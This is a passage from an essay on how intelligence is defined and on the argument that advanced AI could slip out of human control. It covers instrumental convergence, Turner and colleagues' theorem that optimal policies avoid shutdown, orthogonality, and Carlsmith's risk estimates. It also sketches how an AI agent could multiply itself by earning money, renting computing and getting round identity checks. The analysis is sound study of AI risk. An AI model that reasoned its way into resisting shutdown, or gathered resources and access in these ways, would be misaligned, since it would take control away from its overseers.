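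The ranking reverses when the task changes. In BioEd Online's *Robots toddle along with human efficiency*, Ruina points out that the Cornell robot and a similar one from Delft can only walk forwards. Asimo can stand still, even on one foot. The simple machine keeps its advantage only while its task and surroundings suit its legs.

A third robot, built at MIT, shows that a body can also affect learning. Its learning program adjusted 35 numbers by making small random changes and measuring how the walk improved. It usually learned to walk in about ten minutes, or 600 steps, whereas earlier learning programs had needed either a prohibitive number of trials in simulation or some ready-made movements. The legs contain much of the solution before training starts, so in Chollet's terms they count as a prior. A tester who credited the whole achievement to the learning program would overrate the program,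 which might do badly with different legs.

### Affordances, scissors and simple rules

The psychologist James Gibson invented the word "affordance" for an action that a particular setting makes possible for a particular agent. A ledge at the height of an adult's knee affords sitting to the adult but not to a toddler, for whom it is chest-high, so identifying the affordance requires measuring both the ledge and the person. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, made a similar point about reasoning. He compared rational behaviour to the cutting of a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the limited computing ability of whoever faces it as the other. Understanding the behaviour requires studying both.

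The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer turned Simon's comparison into a research programme on ecological rationality, the fit between a decision strategy and the structure of its setting. One strategy he studied with Daniel Goldstein is "take the best". Someone using it to guess which of two cities has more people first checks the most reliable clue, such as whether either city is the national capital. If that clue doesn't distinguish between the cities, they move on to the next most reliable one. They choose based on the first clue that does, and ignore the rest.

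In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared this rule, take the best, with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together. They used 20 sets of real data on subjects such as city populations and school dropout rates. Each method learned from half the cases in each set. On those cases, regression was right 77% of the time and take the best 75%. On the other half, take the best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%, although take the best used an average of 2.4 clues and regression used 7.7.

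Regression has to estimate a weight for every clue, and with few cases some of the weights reflect accidents of the sample. Its disadvantage therefore tends to shrink or reverse as the data grow. The relative weights of the clues matter too. If three clues deserve weights of 4, 2 and 1, a city favoured by the first clue alone beats a city favoured by both of the others, 4 to 3, so ignoring the later clues never leads to a worse choice. If the weights are 3, 2 and 2, the same city loses 3 to 4, and take the best chooses wrongly. The lead of three percentage points is small, but the more important finding is that a rule which discards most of the information can do about as well as one that uses everything, in settings that suit it.

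### The desert ant

Ecological accounts often adopt pluralism, the view that intelligence consists of many capacities with no common scale, whereas realists think it is one measurable capacity. Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with desert ants, which find their way home across ground with almost no landmarks. The ants do this by path integration, which means keeping track of how far they have walked in each direction and combining these distances into a direct line back to the nest. An ant that has gone 30 metres east and then 40 metres north can walk straight back to the nest, which lies √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres away, roughly to the south-west.

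Path integration alone would work badly for the ant in a forest, where obstacles block the straight line and landmarks are more useful. Pluralists conclude that the idea of a best navigator makes no sense without specifying an environment. Realists answer that ants and people both approximate a solution to the same problem, finding the best path under uncertainty, and differ only in how they carry it out. Pluralists reply that "path planning" is a human description imposed on the ant, and that an ant and a person have different problems because they are different agents in different environments.

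As Oldenburg and colleagues present it, that reply contradicts their own account of path integration. They describe the ants as merely "following chemical gradients" that happened to work in evolution, but in path integration the ant keeps track of directions and distances. A ship's navigator without landmarks does the same calculation. A researcher could have an ant and a blindfolded person each try to return to a starting point, and measure how far each one misses by. The comparison would be meaningful however each of them understood the problem.

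The realists' answer doesn't justify an overall ranking, however. Ranking navigators in general requires deciding how much weight to give deserts and how much to give forests. Legg and Hutter's formula sets such weights with a reference machine, and the earlier toy case showed that choosing a different machine can reverse the order. So even if the ant and the person can be measured on the same scale for one task, there may be no such scale for intelligence as a whole.

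If pluralism is right, it also affects how people should describe the future of AI. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that claims of exponential growth in intelligence presuppose a single scale for measuring it. Without that scale, such claims need rewording, perhaps as forecasts of how fast AI systems will produce new research, though these forecasts could still be alarming.

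### When every adaptation counts as intelligent

If intelligence is a good fit with one's surroundings, every surviving species has it. Oldenburg and colleagues accept this consequence, and concede that under pluralism the word "intelligence" no longer distinguishes one thing from another. The archaeologists Abigail Desmond and Michael Haslam welcome a similar conclusion in *What is intelligent life?*, where they argue that intelligence is a label people attach to an assortment of traits that helped their own ancestors. They regard every living species as humanity's equal in evolutionary success, including grasses, which have spread across the world without planning anything.

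One way to keep the word "intelligence" useful is to reserve it for agents that can restore a good fit after their surroundings change. Desmond and Haslam give a relevant example, though they use it to show how observers project intelligence onto animals. California ground squirrels chew shed rattlesnake skin and rub it into their fur, which disguises their scent. They also freeze when a predator is near, because the predators they evolved with notice movement, but they freeze in front of cars too. A squirrel that learned to run from cars but freeze near snakes would show an ability to restore the fit, which the standard behaviour does not show, however well adapted it is.

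This repair makes the ecological account less distinct from Legg and Hutter's. If intelligence means coping with changed surroundings, a tester must ask how many kinds of change an agent can cope with, which is close to asking how it does in their "wide range of environments". The ecological account can still explain why particular strategies work, but its proponents need some notion of range to say that a person is more intelligent than a lawn.

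Oldenburg and colleagues instead suggest replacing "intelligence" with properties such as efficiency, innovativeness and danger to other agents. These properties are relational, meaning that they hold between particular agents. This seems right for danger. Desmond and Haslam note that in 2020 a virus stopped most human travel without any notion of what humans are. Its danger came from how its structure matched human cells and habits, and a score for general problem-solving would not have revealed it.

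### Measuring search from amoebas to flatworms

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, studies problem-solving in cells, tissues and other systems without brains. One might expect such work to favour pluralism, but his group looks for common principles. Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, seek a single account that covers everything from chemical networks inside cells to swarms of animals and engineered systems. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a number for comparing them. It is the cost of reaching a goal by blind search divided by the agent's cost, on a logarithmic scale:

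K = log₁₀(cost of blind search ÷ cost to the agent)

An agent that does no better than chance has K = 0, and each extra point means it is ten times as efficient. Before calculating K, a researcher must define a problem space: the possible states, the moves between them, the moves that physics forbids, a way of scoring states, and how far ahead the agent's predictions reach. The blind searcher must search the same space with the same costs.

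The simplest case is an amoeba that follows a chemical trail to food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. The amoeba takes about 100 seconds. A random walk would take an estimated 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, based on measurements of how amoebas wander without a trail. K, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between these times, is therefore between 2.18 and 2.30. Another standard formula for random walks halves the estimated time but lowers K by only 0.3, which suggests the result is fairly stable.

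The other case is a flatworm in water containing barium chloride. The chemical destroys the worm's head within about three days, but by day 37 the worm has usually grown a new one that tolerates it. About 2,700 genes are either more or less active in the new head than in a normal one. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm had to find the right combination of ten of them, out of about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, testing them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm took 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, which gives K ≈ 21.

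Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate conservative, but it depends almost entirely on the choice of ten genes. With five genes, K would be about 8.6, and with twenty it would be about 44. The estimate also assumes that only one combination works, and K drops by about six if a million would work. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as good as its model of blind search, and they consider it a virtue that researchers must state their assumptions to calculate it. That is fair, but the figure of 21 is still more an illustration of the method than a measurement of the worm.

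The gap between 2 and 21 doesn't show that flatworms are vastly more intelligent than amoebas, either. If an amoeba crawls almost straight to its food at close to top speed, even a perfect navigator in its place would score little more than 2. The worm's problem, as set up, allows a much higher score.

K still improves on Yudkowsky's measure, which divides bits by operations. That measure gave his 40-bit and 80-bit minds the same score, although the first did hardly better than blind search. If each operation tests one guess, K is almost zero for the first mind and 11.8 for the second, so it makes the distinction Yudkowsky wanted.

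The measure shares features with both families of definition. Like optimization-power definitions, it scores results on a common scale, regardless of what the agent is made of. It also gives full credit for abilities supplied by evolution or a designer, which Chollet's formula would discount. But it can't be calculated until someone specifies the setting, the available moves and the goal, as an ecological account would require. Proponents of the two families can therefore agree on a measurement for a particular task, but they still disagree about whether measurements from different problem spaces can be combined into one score.

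### Whether software agents count as situated

All of these examples have bodies, whereas the AI systems in most arguments about loss of control are programs. Brooks's distinction between situated and embodied systems helps in comparing the two. A system is situated if its current surroundings directly influence what it does, and embodied if it has a body through which its actions immediately affect what it senses. An airline reservation system is situated but not embodied, because it responds to thousands of changing requests but only exchanges messages. An industrial robot that repeats a fixed spray-painting routine is embodied but not situated, because it can't perceive the shape of the object in front of it.

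By these definitions, an AI agent that uses a computer is situated, because it receives a picture of the screen or the output of a command, chooses a click or another command, and then receives the result. Etzioni (1993) defended this view in *Intelligence without Robots*, arguing that operating systems and databases are real environments where researchers could study complete agents without the cost of building robots. Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, went further and called such programs embodied in a looser sense, provided that they sense and act over time, pursue an agenda of their own, and affect what they will sense later. One of his examples, Sumpy, moved through a computer's file system compressing and backing up files, and put itself to sleep when the machine was busy.

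People who think the physical body explains intelligence give the opposite answer. *Embodied Intelligence* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines its subject as perceiving, learning and deciding through the interaction of a body with its environment. It cites work by Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier in which shape, friction and the distribution of mass directly affect behaviour, as they do in McGeer's walker. A program has nothing comparable to the walker's legs. Some pluralists also suspect that goals and meanings depend on specific kinds of body. If so, giving a program access to a keyboard would not supply them.

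Someone asking whether an AI agent understands pain or the weight of a brick may have good reason to care that it has no body. But Etzioni's answer is the relevant one for assessing what the agent can do to a computer network. If an agent deletes a patient's records, they are gone, and the agent will find them missing the next time it reads the database.

Franklin also distinguishes actors from instruments. A payroll program changes the world, but in his view the person running it is the actor, like a carpenter using a hammer. A language model that answers a single question is also an instrument. The same model becomes much more like Sumpy when a developer gives it tools, a long-running goal and a loop that returns the results of its actions.

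### Assessing a model together with its setting

The embodied and ecological accounts imply that an evaluator judging whether an AI system is dangerous should assess the model together with its tools, its access and the place where it will work. Oldenburg and colleagues raise a similar question about octopuses, which do much of their neural processing in their arms: does the intelligence belong to the brain, the arms or the whole animal in its surroundings? The same uncertainty applies to a model whose search tool, stored notes and permissions contribute to what it achieves. Claude Opus 4.6's performance on one ARC-AGI-3 game improved sharply after researchers changed only the software around it, which shows how large the contribution from outside the model can be.

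Suppose a hospital has 5,000 staff accounts, and one person in 500 uses one of the ten most common passwords. A crude program that tries all ten on every account gets into ten accounts. If the hospital also requires a code from each person's phone, or locks an account after three wrong guesses, the program gets into few accounts or none. Like the take-the-best heuristic, the program depends on a regularity in its surroundings. A test of only its reasoning ability would give the same result whether or not the hospital had these protections.

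This gives defenders another option besides changing the model. They can remove affordances, for example by denying an agent the password to the backup system or by having a person approve every deletion. People also add affordances without intending to create risk. Shakey's builders adapted the rooms to the robot, and companies now adapt websites and databases so that AI agents can use them more easily. A model that was harmless when its developer tested it can become dangerous a year later because other people changed their software.

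This approach is difficult to apply because one model may work in thousands of companies, each with different tools and permissions, and no evaluator can test every setting. A capable agent can also change its own setting by writing a new tool or asking a colleague for access, which neither a desert ant nor a walking machine can do. An evaluator therefore has to consider the settings an agent could reach as well as the one where it starts. The more settings the agent can reach, the more useful it is to know how well it copes in general, which is what optimization-power definitions were designed to measure.

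## From goal achievement to loss of control

An agent that copes well in many settings is valuable to anyone who can direct it, but dangerous if nobody can. In 1951, Alan Turing thought that machines would at some stage take control. The argument for expecting this has since become more detailed, and most people who now make it rely on an optimization-power definition of intelligence. Some of its steps depend heavily on that definition and others hardly at all.

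### The argument step by step

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, it could design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

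Later writers explained why it might not be docile. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro did so in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will build AI systems that greatly exceed humans at finding effective means to ends in almost every field, perhaps because AI takes over the work of improving AI.
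2. Almost any level of this ability can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Very different final goals give an agent reason to stay in operation, gather resources and keep its goal unchanged (instrumental convergence).
4. Developers don't know how to make sure that a system's final goal is one people could live with.
5. An agent that far exceeds people at finding means to ends will usually prevail when its plans conflict with theirs.
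6. So people could permanently lose control to an AI system that pursues something they don't want.

The definition matters most in premise 2. If intelligence is skill at reaching whatever goal an agent has, the skill doesn't restrict what the goal is. The perfect reward minimizer, for example, steers events as skilfully as AIXI, but toward the opposite goal. But on Mitchell's account, premise 2 is probably false, because general intelligence would bring human-like values with it.

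Bostrom's thesis is only that such combinations are possible "in principle". It doesn't imply that a bad goal is likely, and no company is going to choose one on purpose. The argument needs Premise 4 to show that a bad goal is likely, and Premise 4 is a claim about engineering that doesn't depend on any definition of intelligence.

Premise 5 uses the definition again, on the reasoning that people who resist an agent are part of its environment, so an agent that succeeds in nearly every environment also succeeds against them. But an agent can have a high average across environments and still fail in one where people resist it, as the toy case of the three environments showed. Premise 5 therefore requires an agent that is good at dealing with human opposition in particular.

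In premise 1, the definition identifies what will increase, but not how fast. Whether the explosion follows, as I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would, depends on how much harder each redesign is than the last. Suppose the first redesign takes a year and each new generation works twice as fast as the one before. If every redesign is equally hard, they take 1, ½, ¼ … years, and the endless series takes two years in total. If each redesign is three times as hard as the one before, they take 1, 1.5, 2.25 … years, and progress slows even though the machines keep getting cleverer. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how quickly the easy improvements run out and how much of the work consists of waiting for experiments and new chips.

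Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for the system that would start such a loop, but he later gave the loop a smaller role. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he treats self-improvement as one part of the broader question of how a system's power grows when it gets more resources and further optimization. He notes that Go-playing programs had just improved very fast without anything he would call a seed AI. Premise 1 can therefore be true even if no explosion happens. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so the loop has begun in a weak form, with people still involved.

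Good's version of the argument doesn't need the single scale of intelligence that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions. His machine beats people at each activity, so it is superior however the activities are weighted. The self-improvement loop requires only that the machine be better than people at designing AI.

### Different goals, similar means

Russell illustrates premise 3 with a robot that fetches coffee. It "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. Omohundro's example is a computer with the goal of playing the best possible chess. More processors and a reliable electricity supply would help it, but only if nobody unplugs it. A system also has a reason to protect its goal, because it is less likely to achieve that goal if it will soon have a different one.

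Some critics, including LeCun and Mitchell, have suspected that such stories project human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) address this objection mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state. They ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions, rather than what an agent with one particular reward function would do.

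For example, suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, someone switches it off for good. If it goes right, it can settle permanently in either the library or the workshop. The robot maximizes its long-run average reward, so only its final state matters. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states. Being off has the highest reward in two of them, so going right is optimal in the other four. With 99 rooms on the right instead of two, being off would be best in only one in a hundred cases.

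The general theorem concerns any set of rewards and all the ways of shuffling them among the states. Suppose the long-run outcomes available down one path include a matching copy of everything available down another, and the two sets of outcomes don't overlap with each other or with the remaining alternatives. Then the first path is optimal for at least as many shuffles as the second. The proof pairs each shuffle for which the second path is optimal with one for which the first is optimal, by swapping the rewards of the states in the second path's outcomes with those of their copies. Any extra outcomes down the first path can make it optimal for still more shuffles.

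Turner and colleagues then define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s and a discount factor γ, it is:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average of [V\*(s) − R(s)] over reward functions

V\*(s) is the highest total discounted reward an agent can expect when it starts in s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting there, which the agent can't influence, and the fraction in front converts the total into an amount per step. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a switched-off robot has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A robot that can choose freely between two rooms and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With three rooms, it would have 3/4.

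An agent that is switched off and can't leave that state has no other options, while an agent that stays on usually has many. So Turner and colleagues conclude that, for most reward functions, a policy that maximizes long-run average reward avoids shutdown if it can. The same reasoning applies to dying in the video game Pac-Man. A player that survives can reach thousands of long-run patterns of states, and most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the usual score, favour one of these over the "game over" screen.

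The proof doesn't assume any instinct, so it refutes the objection that only a human-like instinct could make a machine resist being switched off. Whether it predicts what developers' systems will do is a separate question.

### From optimal policies to trained ones

Turner and colleagues state that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. One gap is that "most" counts shuffled reward functions as if each were equally likely, but developers don't choose reward functions by shuffling. They may deliberately reward a robot for letting people switch it off, which gives the highest reward to a state that is unlikely to be optimal under a shuffled reward function. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. That is plausible, but it restates premise 4, which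 the theorem does not establish.

Seeking power is also not always optimal. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a state with a power of 3/4 and one with a power of 2/3. The lower-power state is still the optimal choice for two thirds of the reward functions. For those functions, going through the other state would be a detour, just as walking to the crossroads with the most shops can be for someone who already knows which shop they want.

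The biggest gap is between optimal and trained policies. An optimal policy earns the most reward possible, even if that requires actions no one has ever tried. Training adjusts a system based on what it did in the situations it met. If a system never had a chance to block its shutdown during training, blocking was never tested against complying, even if blocking would have earned far more reward. The system may still learn a general habit of removing obstacles that it later applies to an off switch, or it may learn to stop when asked. Both habits could earn the same reward in training, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the system learns.

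An agent's ability to achieve goals also depends on what it knows. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy buys the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that everyone therefore has the power to win the lottery. They suggest measuring power by the best policy an agent knows about. In their example, an agent has an astronomically long list of actions, and in one place two of them lead to rare extra outcomes. The agent has more power there by the original definition. But until it finds those two actions, it does better in a place with fewer outcomes, which it knows how to reach.

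They also mention a thought experiment by Marvin Minsky in which an agent turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). One proof is weak evidence about what more capable systems would do, but it shows that a system can reach a very hard goal without using every means an ideal maximizer would consider, such as turning the planet into computers.

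Learned behaviour can still resemble optimal behaviour when staying in operation increases reward during training. In Atari games, staying alive helps an agent whether it is rewarded for finishing the game or for discovering something new. Developers who train agents on long tasks with many obstacles should therefore expect some pressure in the direction the theorem describes, and they have to test how strong it is.

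### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) reduces the argument for existential risk from AI to two claims: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon think both claims are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, so the two claims together don't support the conclusion.

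The claim about control concerns general intelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest." The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to whatever goal one has. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental intelligence may be part of general intelligence. But then the thesis holds only for that part, and an agent with general intelligence has other abilities.

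They try each meaning of "intelligence" in both claims. If both claims concern general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to believe that counting grains of sand was the purpose of life could think it over and stop. A machine that exceeds people at all kinds of thinking should be able to do the same.

If both claims concern instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. AlphaGo and its successors already find Go moves that no human would find, but they threaten nobody because they evaluate only positions on the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to step outside the game and take into account its power supply or its opponent's weaknesses. People often step outside games, as when an adult playing chess with a small child decides that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and loses on purpose.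 Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can step far enough outside the game to plan a robbery could not go further and ask whether winning matters.

They illustrate this with an imaginary program called AlphaGo+++. According to the standard argument, it could think that it should rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently could not think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They think this boundary is arbitrary.

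Their comparison of a foot soldier with a general is meant to show the difference between the two kinds of intelligence. The soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while the general keeps reassessing what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. But the comparison weakens their argument, because the general has a much wider view than the soldier and still never asks whether the other side deserves to win. An agent can freely revise its intermediate goals to serve a final goal that stays the same.

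Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, makes the fuller version of this reply, arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. Even reasoning about ethics can help an agent persuade or predict people.

He agrees that a superintelligent Go player could think about promises, because it can think about anything that people can, but it need not reach the same conclusions. More intelligence also makes some thoughts harder to accept, such as the belief that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs. Another example is the statement that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. For an agent whose only goal is to win at Go, utility means games won, so killing everyone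 has exactly zero utility if the number of games won stays the same. The statement is therefore false by the agent's own standard, and correct reasoning leads the agent not to accept it.

Häggström also explains why reflection would rarely change a machine's final goal. A machine built to maximize the number of paperclips might consider whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would judge both goals by how many paperclips would result, and by that standard switching is almost always a mistake. He allows exceptions, such as a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the new goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine would then rewrite its own goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

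The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't simply recognize that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. This answer is logically hard to fault, but it makes the claim about stable goals true by definition. We still don't know whether any machine that people build will have a final goal in this strict sense.

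### What moral realism leaves open

Someone who believes in objective morality can reject Häggström's standard of comparison. On that view, killing everyone is wrong whatever anyone's goals are, and a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover this. Häggström admits that his reasoning would fail if this were true, and that his answer to Lindenfors was partly circular because it assumed that stable final goals of any kind are possible.

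He points out, though, that the machine would change course only if three claims were all true: there are objective moral facts (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them would move it to act accordingly. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute each part of it. Müller and Cannon themselves mention the old problem with the third claim, that people can know what is right and fail to do it, but they think anyone who uses this problem to defend the argument must explain how an agent could have moral insight without moral motivation. Harris's example of sociopaths suggests one way such an agent could exist.

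Even if all three claims are true, humans might not survive. Bostrom considers the possibility that the correct morality requires maximizing pleasure. A machine that acted on it would rearrange matter into whatever form feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which is surely not the human brain. He proposes leaving people the Milky Way and converting the other hundred billion or so galaxies. Müller and Cannon also accept that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it, and they note that it would be odd to call extinction a "risk" if those arguments were right.

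Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with a middle possibility between a world where almost any goal is stable and one where every intelligent agent ends up with the same morality. Reflection might lead agents towards one of several stable sets of goals, depending on the goals they start with. Developers would then have to make sure a system starts close enough to a good set.

The argument's conclusion is about risk, so doubt about moral realism can lower the probability of disaster but not eliminate it. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that the Tall Order is true, and that the true morality protects people, should halve their estimate of that probability. Häggström's own estimate for the next hundred years was about 10%.

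The charge of equivocation fails because "intelligence" can mean instrumental intelligence across a wide range of settings in every premise. The Go program's narrow range keeps it from being dangerous. Müller and Cannon nearly accept the practical conclusion, since they agree that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage if people design or use it badly.

Orthogonality shows only that a machine could be brilliant and have a terrible goal, which is a reason not to rely on intelligence to produce decency. It doesn't show how often training will produce such a machine. It also describes agents with one fixed final goal, while a language model's behaviour can change with the wording of a request. A model without a settled goal may be less likely to carry out a plan that takes years, but a person or an unlucky situation may also push it towards a harmful aim more easily.

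### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the argument at an earlier step. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they write that "intelligence is not the property at stake" in assessing AI's effects on the world. They argue that the relevant property is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They split "intelligence" into capability and power partly to rebut the idea that superintelligent machines would make human labour unnecessary, according to a passage Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes on his blog.

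Narayanan and Kapoor argue that humans owe most of their power to tools and institutions rather than to their brains. A savanna-dweller brought to the present could not predict an election, even though the people who do so have much the same biology. Because AI is another tool people can use, they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who use it, and they consider it misleading to compare a machine with an unaided person.

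A follow-up guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, applies this to self-improvement. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A better model doesn't get a new drug through a clinical trial any sooner if patients still need two years to show an effect. Their own example of how slowly institutions adopt technology is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century equipment despite the obvious drawbacks. Harm, like benefit, comes when somebody deploys a system, so people have many chances to intervene.

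dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, singles out one diagram in the essay as the heart of the disagreement. People who worry about superintelligence assume that more capability leads more or less automatically to more power, so they concentrate on controlling the powerful system. Narayanan and Kapoor place a separate step between the two and concentrate on that step. For the numbered argument, this means that premise 5 doesn't follow from premise 1. A system could be far better than people at finding means to ends and still have no means to use.

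The obvious reply is that a capable agent can acquire means, which is largely the subject of Premise 3. If tools, money and allies turn capability into power, then an agent that is good at finding means to ends will see their value, and a general problem-solver should be better than most at getting them. People who rise to power usually start without it. An AI agent could earn money by working online, use it to rent computers, and hire or persuade people to do what it can't do itself.

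A rough calculation shows both the force of this reply and its limits. Suppose an agent can do work worth $50 an hour and needs $5 an hour of rented computing. After one hour it can pay for ten copies of itself for the next hour, and those ten can then pay for a hundred. Without obstacles, a million copies would be at work after six hours. In practice, there are not a million suitable jobs waiting, the price of computing would rise, banks check their customers' identities, and somebody would notice. All of these obstacles are external, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument predicts.

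But some external limits are easier to get around than others. A shortage of chips affects every agent, however clever, while an identity check stops only an agent that can't forge a document or find a person willing to sign. Air traffic control has kept its old equipment because everyone involved has to follow procurement rules, which a thief would ignore. The slowness of institutions is therefore a good reason to expect AI's legitimate benefits to spread gradually, but a much weaker reason to expect gradual effects from an agent that ignores the rules, or from people who use one to break them.

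dkalish adds that commercial pressure and competition between the United States and China will push companies and governments past many of the obstacles. An agent may not need to seize access that its owners are already eager to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe their view as partly a prescription, would presumably answer that this is exactly what policy should prevent. They recommend old principles of computer security such as least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires. They also think that keeping AI under control without solving alignment is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

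That confidence depends partly on forecasts about capability, although Narayanan and Kapoor's general framework is not supposed to depend on them. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Persuasion matters because an AI that cannot act physically can use it to get people to act for it. The prediction looks less secure now that Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), have found AI more persuasive than debate champions, although persuading someone of a debating point is easier than persuading them to hand over a password. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, a claim that is less safe today.

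Their distinction is still useful because it exposes a step that is often missing from the argument. How fast an agent can gain power depends on its starting access, the strength of the barriers around it and the vigilance of the people who might stop it, as well as its capability. Those people will have AI too, so the right comparison is between the machine and people with AI systems of their own, provided that those systems are about as capable as the machine and work for their users. If all the available systems came from the same flawed training, they might all fail the second condition at once.

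### Carlsmith's version without "intelligence"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith rewrote the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Where others refer to intelligence, he uses three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, political or military strategy, and persuasion.
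- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what it would gain from having power over people and its surroundings.

He then divides the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

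| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Building systems with all three properties becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still seem attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage, over a trillion dollars in all | 65% |
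| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The individual figures are guesses, and dividing the story into many steps can by itself make the total low. The table is more useful for locating disagreements than for estimating the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would mainly object to the fifth step, since they expect people and institutions to contain the damage. Müller and Cannon's question about reflection belongs in the third step, where it becomes a question about what training produces.

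Carlsmith's version also deals more easily with the examples that cause trouble for "intelligence". A chess program plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model of the world contains only the board. A weather model may outperform every human forecaster, but it makes no plans. AlphaGo+++ becomes alarming once it is imagined to have a model of banks, bribes and off switches. Nobody has to decide whether any of these systems is "really" intelligent or where it falls on a single scale. A system could also have all three properties and still be very bad at many things that people do well, so Carlsmith's argument, unlike Good's, doesn't require a machine that surpasses people at everything.

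The definition of advanced capability also connects skill directly to power, because it selects tasks by the influence they confer. This accommodates part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection and makes the list of relevant tasks depend on the world as well as the machine. For example, skill at persuasion confers less power where important decisions need approval from several people.

Some questions that a definition of intelligence was supposed to settle remain open. "The best humans" could mean experts working alone or experts with the latest AI tools, and a system might meet the first standard years before the second. Someone also has to decide how much planning is enough to count. Optimization-power definitions judge a system only by its results, whereas Carlsmith refers to models inside the system, which evaluators can't easily inspect. Vastola's impossibly large book contains no plans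 in the ordinary sense, but that wouldn't make a person who followed its advice on how to take over a country any less dangerous.

Carlsmith's list also includes no account of how the three properties develop together. Training a model to do long engineering projects probably improves its planning in general, but it may or may not improve its understanding of who could switch it off. The list calls for testing both engineering and persuasion, but a developer who has tested a new model only on engineering can't use it to infer how worried to be about persuasion.

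## Does a general score predict dangerous abilities?

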